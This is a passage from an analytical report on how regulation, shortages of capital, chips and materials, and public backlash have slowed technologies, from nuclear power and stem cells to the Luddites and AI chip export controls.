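France made the opposite choice with much the same technology. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government adopted the Messmer Plan, without public or parliamentary debate, to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. Large protests achieved little. France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, taking on average 2.6 years less per reactor than the United States. Managers at the state utility saved engineers' improvements for the next series of reactors instead of changing the current design. Nuclear power came to supply about 70% of French electricity.

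Germany's anti-nuclear movement began with opposition to a plant at Wyhl and helped to create the Green Party. Regulatory costs rose less than in the United States, but nobody began building a German reactor after 1982. A government of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a gradual phase-out. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then restored the phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last plants closed in April 2023.

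Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, a few months after Fukushima.

Germany and Italy therefore gave up nuclear power through open political decisions, while the United States nearly stopped building reactors without ever deciding to.

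### The value forgone

Heninger estimates what the United States lost by supposing that 20% of its electricity came from new nuclear plants instead of coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. With construction costs as low as South Korea's, nuclear power might be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, so the direct saving is

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Replacing that much coal would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution and $30 billion of damage from climate change. If the new plants replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would almost disappear, and they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and $20 billion of climate damage.

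The comparison with gas is now more relevant. Coal's share of US electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so the coal calculation involves replacing all the remaining coal power. The South Korean costs are also uncertain, because the utility supplied them without an independent audit. Even the lower estimate is a large loss, though small compared with the whole US economy.

Heninger cites a study by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha on the closure of about half of Germany's nuclear plants. Each year, the closures added $1.6 billion in operating costs, caused $1.8 billion in climate damage and killed 1,100 people. The benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

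### The attempt to restart in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The agency has since issued permits much faster. In March 2026 it approved construction of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, according to The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*. In September the NRC (2026) approved a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after a 14-month review.

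A third permit, for four reactors at Long Mott in Texas, followed in November. The reactors would mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical site. The permit was the first US construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, as World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports.

None of these permits allows a plant to operate. Long Mott needs a separate licence before it can load fuel, according to the NRC announcement reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns the Clinch River site, had not announced a construction date when it received its permit. Efforts to restart the Palisades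 plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, are still under way.

The reforms have clearly shortened approval times, but nobody will know whether they have reduced costs until these plants are built. Long Mott's separate permits for building and operating resemble the system that exposed plants to new rules in the 1970s. The NRC offered a combined licence from the 1990s to avoid that problem, but builders then needed approval for every departure from the agreed design, which worsened the delays at Vogtle. Neither system works well if the design or the rules keep changing.

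### Measured effects in other fields

Nuclear power is an extreme case, and a rule that applies to every industry usually has a far smaller effect on each. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French labour law using a sample of 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The law becomes much more demanding once a firm has 50 employees, when it must, for example, set up a works council and a health and safety committee.

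Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Since those firms might have differed in other ways, the economists also looked at what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets. Exporters typically patented more about two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees did not, apparently because growth would have taken them over the 50-employee threshold.

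Using a model fitted to these results, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. In their model the slower growth is permanent, and after a century the economy is about six years behind. If ideas get harder to find, as in the growth model earlier in this report, a permanent 5.7% cut in research causes a delay of only about a year and a half. The rules also deterred incremental inventions but had no measurable effect on radical ones, so counting patents may overstate the loss to technology.

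Restrictions on funding can have large effects in a single field, but scientists often find ways around them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited the field's founding work. They compared US authors with foreign ones, and used RNA interference, another new field of biology that the policy did not affect, to estimate what would have happened without it.

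US output fell 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, but the shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007. The top 25 US universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The policy restricted only federal money, so laboratories with other funding could carry on, whereas a nuclear developer without a licence cannot proceed even with private funding.

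Restrictions can also apply to research methods. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which can show whether it works much sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease. Ethics boards rarely approve these trials. Researchers ran at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018, while covid alone has had about 6,000 clinical trials of all kinds. The first covid challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

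AI Impacts suggests that earlier challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a much higher estimate of 100,000 to a million lives and $1–10 trillion. Both estimates require that manufacturers could have supplied doses sooner if the results had come sooner, which is far from certain. There was also a serious ethical objection to infecting volunteers with a new disease that doctors could not reliably treat. The restriction on challenge trials delayed covid vaccines by months at most, and vaccine research as a whole continued.

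### Leakage and its limits

Stem cell research is a clear case of scientists working around a restriction. US scientists raised private funds and worked with foreign laboratories, and papers with both US and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001. Other scientists could switch to adult or animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict.

Regulation is less likely to push work abroad when the work depends on a cluster of specialists, suppliers, investors and universities in one place. Such clusters take decades to build, and a rule that breaks one up does not automatically create another elsewhere. Many of the people will find work in a different industry at home. Countries with looser rules may also lack the money or expertise to take over the work.

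Reactor development can move to other countries, but sometimes only after a long delay. South Korea and China kept building, and seem to have finished several recent reactors in under six years without large overruns. But new types of reactor made little progress anywhere for decades. Germany ran an experimental pebble-bed reactor, which holds its fuel in balls instead of rods, from 1967 to 1988. China began generating power from a reactor based on it only in 2021, more than 30 years after the German reactor shut down. The Long Mott reactors are the first of this type that the NRC has approved.

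Copying a finished technology is generally easier than taking over unfinished research, because the copier knows the technology works and can often buy the designs or hire people who have built it. Regulation in a few leading countries can therefore slow invention worldwide, even though it cannot stop other countries from using what already exists. One of the main questions in the dispute over a long ban on AI is how far this holds for software.

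### What a regulatory halt would require

Regulation could halt technological progress as a whole only if it were as severe as the US nuclear rules, covered most fields and applied in every leading country at once. French labour law covers nearly every industry but reduces innovation by only a few per cent. The US nuclear rules almost stopped the construction of nuclear plants, but they covered only one industry, and engineers and investors could move to others. The growth model implies that even if regulation removed 90% of research in every field and country, technology would advance by about 18% over the next 50 years, compared with 95% without the cut.

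Different agencies regulate medicines, aircraft, power stations and chemicals, and they respond to different accidents and pressure groups. They probably would not all tighten their rules enough to halt technological progress at the same time unless there were a general hostility to new technology or a government set out to stop it.

In *The World Forager Elite*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that regulators now belong to a single worldwide culture, which would explain why strict regulation in one country did not give others a reason to take the lead. In his account, influential people in many countries talk to one another and reach a consensus, and the authorities follow it because they will get more blame for a failure if they have done something unusual. His examples include aviation rules, the near-universal refusal to clone humans, and how quickly governments adopted lockdowns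 in 2020. The first countries to develop a technology also tend to set the standards that later ones copy.

If this is right, leakage offers much less protection than you would expect from the number of countries, because most of them would make the same decision. It would also explain why China did not break with other countries over human cloning, even though many people had expected it to.

Nuclear policy is strong evidence against the idea that countries generally converge on similar regulation. France generates most of its electricity from nuclear power and Italy generates none, although they are neighbours with similar incomes and close political ties. Hanson allows that nuclear power may be a special case because of its link to weapons, but that link ought to have made policies more alike. Countries also differed on stem cell research, which South Korea, Singapore and Israel openly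 supported while the United States restricted it. Hanson chose the examples of convergence to illustrate the idea, and nobody seems to have counted how often countries' policies agree across a representative set of technologies.

A reader of Hanson's post suggested a less worrying explanation for some of the agreement, which is that regulators converge on good practice, as when aviation authorities learn from the same crashes. Such convergence would be strongest for technologies with visible dangers, and would give governments no reason to restrict the many technologies that seem harmless.

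Even a worldwide consensus might not last long enough to halt a technology. Hanson observes that policy now varies much more over time than between countries. If governments tend to adopt rules together, they may also abandon them together. For decades nearly all governments followed the United States in allocating radio frequencies by administrative decision, but from the 1990s many, including the United States, began to auction them.

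## How shortages of capital, chips and materials act on progress

Research can also slow down when nobody will pay for it or when researchers cannot get the equipment they need. Such shortages usually delay work or move it to organisations with more money. The Great Depression hit US inventors hard, but technology as a whole kept advancing.

### Why research is hard to finance

Research often pays off late, which makes it sensitive to the cost of capital. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 due in 15 years is worth $48 today, and at 10% it is worth $24. The same rise cuts the value of a payment due in three years by only 13%. So when money becomes scarce, long projects tend to lose their funding first.

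Lenders have little to seize if a research project fails, because a half-finished experiment has almost no resale value. Investors are also hard to win over, since an inventor who explains an idea fully enough to convince them may give it away. Hall and Lerner (2010), in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, point out that at least half of research spending usually goes on the pay of scientists and engineers. Much of the knowledge this spending pays for is in their heads, and the firm loses it if they leave. Established firms therefore try to keep research spending steady and mostly fund it from their own profits, which a lone inventor or a start-up cannot do.

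A shortage of money, for example, slowed the British engineer Frank Whittle much more than it slowed the jet engine. He let his patent on a jet engine lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee and the Air Ministry would not pay it. He found investors the next year and ran an engine in 1937, but Hans von Ohain in Germany, backed by the aircraft maker Heinkel, got a jet aircraft into the air first, in 1939.

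### Invention in the Great Depression

In the Great Depression, US output fell by 26% and almost a third of the country's banks suspended business. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022) show in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* that independent inventors, who worked outside firms, produced 227,000 patents in the 1920s but only 133,000 in the 1930s, a fall of 41%. Firms' patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000, so the total fell by about 20%.

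Yet the economist Alexander Field (2003) called the 1930s *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*. He estimated that total factor productivity in the private economy outside farming grew about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s. Industrial laboratories employed about 6,300 research staff in 1927 and nearly 28,000 in 1940.

Babina and colleagues tested whether the financial crisis itself caused the fall in independent patents by comparing counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties where none did. Independent patenting fell 13% more in the counties with suspensions, and the gap lasted for 70 years. Falls in retail sales and rises in unemployment did not predict the drop in the same way, which suggests that the main problem was a lack of finance rather than of customers.

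Independent inventors rarely borrowed from banks, however. They used their own savings or raised money from wealthy people nearby. In a sample of 114 early investors in technology firms of the early 1920s, 66% lived in the same city as the firm. The bank suspensions probably show where these people had lost money or become unwilling to risk it.

In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas (2014) studied firms with research laboratories. Firms in counties with more bank distress produced fewer and less important patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. But many of the firms that did the most research were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital, so the damage to innovation nationwide was limited.

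These findings are compatible, partly because the lost patents were mostly minor ones. In an earlier version of *Crisis Innovation*, Babina and colleagues found that inventors in the harder-hit counties filed fewer patents, but later inventors cited those patents about as many times in total. Many inventors also seem to have taken jobs in large firms. Patenting by large firms rose in the distressed counties, especially among the young and inexperienced inventors who had become least able to work alone.

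Field's productivity figures are also weaker evidence about invention during the crisis than they first appear. Much of the productivity growth in the 1930s came from wider use of earlier inventions and from public spending on roads, and a drop in invention in 1932 might not have affected productivity until the 1940s. The growth of industrial laboratories is better evidence. The laboratory at the chemical company DuPont, for example, produced nylon in 1935.

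Field's ranking is also in dispute. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) re-estimated productivity growth with better measures of workers' skills and concluded that the 1930s did not have the century's fastest growth. Even on their figures, productivity growth came nowhere near halting in that decade.

None of these studies shows how much faster technology would have advanced without the Depression. A comparison between counties cannot detect damage that affected all of them equally. If the 20% fall in patents reflected an equal fall in useful research, the growth model described earlier would put technology about two years behind by the end of the decade. In that model, the gap would then close if research returned to its old path.

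### Scarce materials

A shortage raises a material's price, which gives buyers a reason to use less and other producers a reason to supply more. In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic devices. It cut its export quota by 40% that year, and shipments to Japan stopped temporarily during a territorial dispute. The prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold.

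Rare earth prices fell steeply within about two years. *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (Gholz, 2014) describes how manufacturers redesigned products to need less of the metals, while Chinese exporters smuggled them or sold them in forms that the quota did not cover. Mines in Australia and the United States also increased production. The episode was expensive for some manufacturers but had little visible effect on the technologies that used rare earths.

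A scarce item is much harder to replace when it is an advanced product. Opening a mine takes years, but the methods are well known. A country that cannot buy the best computer chips has to learn to make them, and only a few firms know how.

### US controls on chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The chip designer Nvidia responded with versions for China that stayed just under the limits, mainly by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. The department banned sales of those versions to China a year later, and in December 2024 it also restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands has never allowed its company ASML to sell China the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

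The policy has been inconsistent. In 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia designed for China, and then allowed them again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

Some Chinese companies got round the controls by buying smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Other companies rented chips in foreign data centres, which the controls did not prevent.

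Chinese firms also developed substitutes. Zhipu trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Replacing ASML's machines is taking much longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip.

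Another method, distillation, needs few chips. A developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic thinks its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

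### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models were a few months behind American ones in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that closed models had mostly reached the same scores as downloadable models two to six months before the downloadable models were released, according to a Japanese summary on HeadTopics. On 3 December the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

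The research group Epoch AI finds a similar average gap of four months between downloadable and closed models since January 2026. This only approximates the gap between the countries, because not all downloadable models are Chinese and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. ChinaTalk reports that Epoch's longer-run average for Chinese models is about seven months.

All of these figures may be too low. US companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this. Developers can also tune a model to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 tests, put downloadable models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on tests with private questions.

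It is difficult to tell how much of the gap is due to the export controls. IFP estimates that the leading US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about half of that. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If Chinese labs would have had four times as much computing power without the controls, the controls set them back about six and a half months before distillation. The true figure could be well above or below this, because US labs would have had more money for chips even without the controls.

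Chinese labs could copy methods and outputs from better-equipped competitors, and ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If every country had the same chip shortage, there would be no better-equipped labs to copy, so AI progress could slow by more than the small gap suggests.

### A crash in AI funding

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's figures for capital spending in 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for the four companies other than Oracle. Those four spent about $410 billion in 2025.

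This spending has made Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow negative. Their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in, so they have to cover the difference from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares. Large firms kept inventing through the Depression partly because they could pay for research from their own income, but the AI build-out has begun to outgrow that income. Both companies could probably restore positive cash flow by building less. But if several large buyers cut back together, chipmakers and data centre builders that had borrowed to meet their orders could fail.

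The build-out has also caused a shortage of memory chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of the available manufacturing capacity. It expects the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and personal computers to fall about 14%, as Android Authority reported in December. An AI crash would therefore make memory cheaper for everyone else, at least until manufacturers closed factories.

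How much a crash would slow AI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from more computing power. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that most recent gains came from better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared.

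Training a model with 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, would cost roughly $140 million, or about one five-thousandth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. This estimate assumes that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, so that training takes about 70 million chip-hours, and that each chip-hour costs $2. Even if AI investment fell by 90%, somebody could still afford to train models of this size.

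The final training run is only part of the cost of a model. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So even if better algorithms account for most of the recent gains, finding them may still depend on growing supplies of chips.

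Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how AI progress depends on growth in computing power. They measure AI ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI agents complete about half the time. In their model, spending on computing power also pays for better algorithms, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, the time horizon would take twice as long to double.

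Their model assumes that AI cannot keep improving itself through software alone. This looks like a less safe assumption now that AI does a growing share of the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this shift to speed up progress even if training runs do not get much larger, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming efficient, but its models' results make it hard to believe that progress would stop as soon as computing power stopped growing.

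A crash would also leave the existing chips in place. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI labs probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so the surviving labs could rent or buy capacity from firms that had failed. Similarly, after the telecommunications crash of 2001, later internet companies got cheap use of optical fibre cables that bankrupt firms had laid. Chips lose value much faster than cables, so the benefit would last perhaps five years.

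The greater harm would come from slower growth in research effort. The earlier estimate that a permanent 50% cut would delay progress by less than three months assumed that AI research effort kept growing 25-fold a year. If a crash reduced that growth to twofold, effort would take more than four and a half years to grow as much as it would otherwise have grown in one. A severe crash could therefore easily delay AI by several years.

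AI has been through funding droughts before. In 1966 a US government committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most US funding for it ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report that led Britain to cut AI research to a few universities. Funding fell sharply again in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules. These droughts ended careers and companies, but small groups kept working. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs developed neural networks that read handwriting in 1989, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network with a long-lasting memory in 1997. Meanwhile, buyers of personal computers and video games paid for the development of faster chips, which AI researchers could use when funding returned. A new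 drought might slow chip development more than earlier ones did, because spending on AI now funds so much of the chip industry.

### What a financial halt would require

A shortage of capital can stop a field that depends on one very expensive machine. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. The country had already spent about $2 billion on it. Physicists in Europe built the cheaper Large Hadron Collider, which found the Higgs boson in 2012 but reaches only about a third of the energy planned for the Texas machine. More than 30 years after the cancellation, nobody has built an accelerator that powerful.

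Most research can continue on a smaller scale, and a financial crisis creates some pressure towards recovery because scientists and equipment become cheaper and anyone who still has money can choose among good projects that have lost their backers. Governments can also pay for research when private investors will not. Research is a small enough part of the economy that a country could maintain it even after becoming much poorer. If a country spends 3% of its output on research and its output then falls by 26%, as US output did in the Depression, it could keep research spending at its old level by raising the share to about 4%.

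A capital shortage would halt progress only if it exhausted large firms' profits and governments' budgets in every leading country and lasted for decades. No recorded financial crisis has come close. US output passed its 1929 level again in about 1936, and even in the worst years of the Depression many large firms had enough income to pay for research. Loans and share prices can collapse within weeks, but factories, laboratories and trained people mostly survive, so production can recover once credit returns.

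A shortage could last much longer if those physical assets disappeared too. Advanced chips are probably the most exposed, since production depends on ASML's machines and on a small number of factories, many in Taiwan, where a war could destroy them. Even then, engineers elsewhere would know that such chips were possible and roughly how to make them. Rebuilding might take many years, but a lasting halt would also require that nobody had the resources or desire to try.

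## How mass backlash forms and when it stops a technology

A mass backlash usually begins when a new technology harms people or they fear it will. If they can organise, they may persuade or frighten the government into blocking it. Many movements fail at that point because the government protects the technology instead.

### Why losers turn to politics

The economic historian Joel Mokyr points out in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997) that people in a market can vote for a new product by buying it, but can't vote against it. A weaver who refuses to buy factory cloth doesn't stop anyone else from buying it. People who lose from a technology therefore look for help outside the market, from guilds, courts, parliaments or mobs.

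In theory the winners could pay the losers to accept the change, since a useful invention creates more than it destroys. Mokyr thinks this rarely happens directly, because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses, and each winner would rather let the others pay.

Mokyr describes a society's decision about a technology as a weighted mixture of three methods:

G = aG_M + βG_D + (1 − a − β)G_V.

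G_M is the market's decision, G_D is the decision of a smaller body such as a parliament, a court or a violent mob, and G_V is the result of a popular vote. Each is 1 for adoption and 0 for rejection. The weights can stand for the share of technologies that a society decides on by each method. Losers can try to improve their chances by reducing a, for example through a licensing law, and by influencing whoever then decides.

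Skilled workers tend to resist harder than the owners of old machines. An owner can sell the machines and buy new ones, but a worker of 50 can't easily replace a skill that took decades to learn. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992), Mokyr adds that resistance is more likely to succeed if the losers live close together, work in an old trade and have organised before. It also helps them if the gains are spread thinly over millions of consumers.

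Whether a backlash stops a technology depends crucially on the attitude of the authorities. In 1551 England banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, and the ban held until the late eighteenth century. Parliament repealed it in 1809, after fierce lobbying by its supporters and opponents. Mokyr argues that Britain industrialised early partly because its government had begun to side consistently with innovators, although British workers resisted new machines too.

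### Why rulers block technology

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a different explanation, most fully in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). They argue that people who lose only income usually lack the power to block a technology. Powerful people can often tax the gains, so they have little reason to resist when they lose income. They have a much stronger reason when economic change threatens their hold on power.

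A simplified version of the model shows the trade-off. Suppose that a ruler takes a fixed share of national output and that a new technology would raise output by a fraction s. The ruler's chance of staying in power is p without the technology and q with it. Allowing the technology pays only if

q(1 + s) > p.

If s is 20%, a ruler whose chance of survival would fall from 90% to 60% will block the technology, because 0.6 × 1.2 is 0.72, which is less than 0.9, but a ruler whose chance would fall from 99% to 97% will allow it. Rulers who face strong competition will tend to allow it too, because blocking growth would help their rivals. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect the most blocking from rulers who are fairly secure but could lose that security.

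The rulers of Austria and Russia were slow to allow railways and factories because they feared that these would spread revolution. A foreign threat gives such rulers a reason to allow them, since a backward country may lose a war. Russia began building railways in earnest after its defeat in the Crimean War in 1856.

Acemoglu has since suggested a parallel between the uneven spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century and today's decisions about AI. The parallel is imperfect because a government might expect AI to strengthen its hold on power, for example through better surveillance.

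### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 onwards, first in Nottinghamshire and then in Yorkshire, Lancashire and neighbouring counties. Many of them had nothing against new machines, although their name now stands for hatred of technology. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called much of what they did "collective bargaining by riot" and described how knitters in the Midlands smashed old and new frames alike to force wage concessions from employers (*The machine breakers*, 1952). The historian Carl Griffin takes a similar view in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. The protesters mostly objected to how machines changed their work and pay.

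The government responded with 12,000 troops, a larger force than Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808. Machine breaking became a capital crime. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

Widespread local sympathy protected the Luddites from informers but gave them no influence over Parliament or the army. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced any of them, although many small employers must have known who they were.

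Machine breakers also often acted too late. Employers usually introduced machines in good years, when displaced workers could find other jobs. By the time hardship returned, new workers were running the machines, and the displaced workers could no longer stop production by walking out. Mokyr finds that in western England, where resistance was better organised, the woollen industry declined as other regions took its trade.

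### The Captain Swing riots

Farm labourers did rather better in the Captain Swing riots, named after the mythical figure whose name rioters signed on threatening letters. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of about five.

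In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified machines from 549 newspaper advertisements, mostly for farms on sale or to let, and from agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

That difference could have had another cause, so the study also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots from 1830, but had not been more riotous before. By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That figure can't be literally right, because with about 600 recorded machines it implies 3,900 riots, more than actually happened. The advertisements probably missed most machines, so each recorded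 one stands for several. The evidence that machines were an important cause is still strong.

Jobs elsewhere seem to have made people less likely to riot over machines. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half.

The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted. Some local officials had sided with the rioters. Magistrates advised farmers to give up their machines, and around Hindon in Wiltshire farmers left them out for the crowd to break. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, had to remind magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property.

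Hobsbawm judged that the riots probably destroyed most of the threshing machines in the affected areas, and Mokyr thinks they slowed the machines' spread. In a 2018 policy brief summarising their research, Caprettini and Voth reported that farmers in riot areas later avoided new machines of all kinds, and that patenting was lower closer to the unrest. An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* says the slowdown lasted decades. The 2020 article does not repeat these findings, so they deserve less weight. Even if they are right, the riots only delayed machines in parts of one country, and mechanical threshing became normal in England later in the century.

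Hand weavers, who had as much to lose as the farm workers who opposed threshing machines, rioted against power looms in the 1820s, but Mokyr finds that they did not slow the looms' adoption. A farmer with one threshing machine was much easier to frighten than a factory owner, because rioters could set fire to the dry straw in his barn.

### China's Cultural Revolution

The closest modern case of a mass movement turned against scientists is China's Cultural Revolution. Unlike the English rioters, its crowds had the support of the country's leader, Mao Zedong. In 1966 Mao, who wanted to defeat rivals in the Communist Party, urged students to attack officials and "bourgeois" experts. Young militants called Red Guards beat and humiliated teachers and researchers, and the authorities later sent many scientists to do farm work. By the official count, persecution killed 229 people at the Chinese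 Academy of Sciences.

Chinese universities stopped admitting students in 1966. Some reopened from 1970 but chose students largely for their class background and politics. The national entrance examination did not return until December 1977, and postgraduate training stopped for about 12 years. Most scientific journals closed in 1966, and a few reappeared in the early 1970s.

Weapons research fared much better. Premier Zhou Enlai and the army protected the main projects, and China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched its first satellite in April 1970. But in 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading expert on missile materials, and Zhou then ordered special protection for key scientists.

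Researchers also made a few civilian discoveries in the same years. A secret military project, begun in 1967 to protect soldiers in Vietnam from malaria, led Tu Youyou's team to the drug artemisinin. The agronomist Yuan Longping and his colleagues had developed high-yielding hybrid rice by 1973. Both projects had an obvious practical use, which made them easier to defend politically than theoretical research, which had much less protection.

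Chinese science began to recover soon after Mao died in 1976. About 5.7 million people took the 1977 university entrance examination, competing for fewer than 300,000 places. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told a national science conference that scientists were part of the working class, and the government began sending students abroad. China had lost about a decade of training, but its scientists could learn what the rest of the world had discovered in the meantime. They could not have done so if every country had gone through the same upheaval.

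The Cultural Revolution was also a campaign against experts more than against technology. Mao wanted tractors and hydrogen bombs, and expected workers and peasants to invent things themselves. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a mass movement could make a government give up technology, but it shows that a government can wreck most of a country's civilian research within months by encouraging a crowd to do it.

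### How scientists held back geoengineering

A small group of experts can sometimes stop research that the public would hardly notice. The leading proposal for geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that this would have direct costs of $1–10 billion a year and could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opponents fear it would shift rainfall or weaken efforts to cut emissions.

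Before 2006, publishing on geoengineering was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo that year with a paper that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, their reports to governments did not recommend experiments, and public funders rarely paid for any. AI Impacts argues that the lack of outdoor experiments also prevents deployment, because large countries are unwilling to use a method whose risks nobody has measured outdoors.

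Environmental groups then opposed the few experiments that were funded. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental organisations published a letter against the plan. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and Harvard abandoned the whole experiment in 2024.

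Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) estimates that public opposition raised the chance of this cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. Its estimate for SPICE, a British experiment cancelled in 2012, is 10 to 30 points. SPICE's lead scientist blamed that cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent, though the team had also expected protests.

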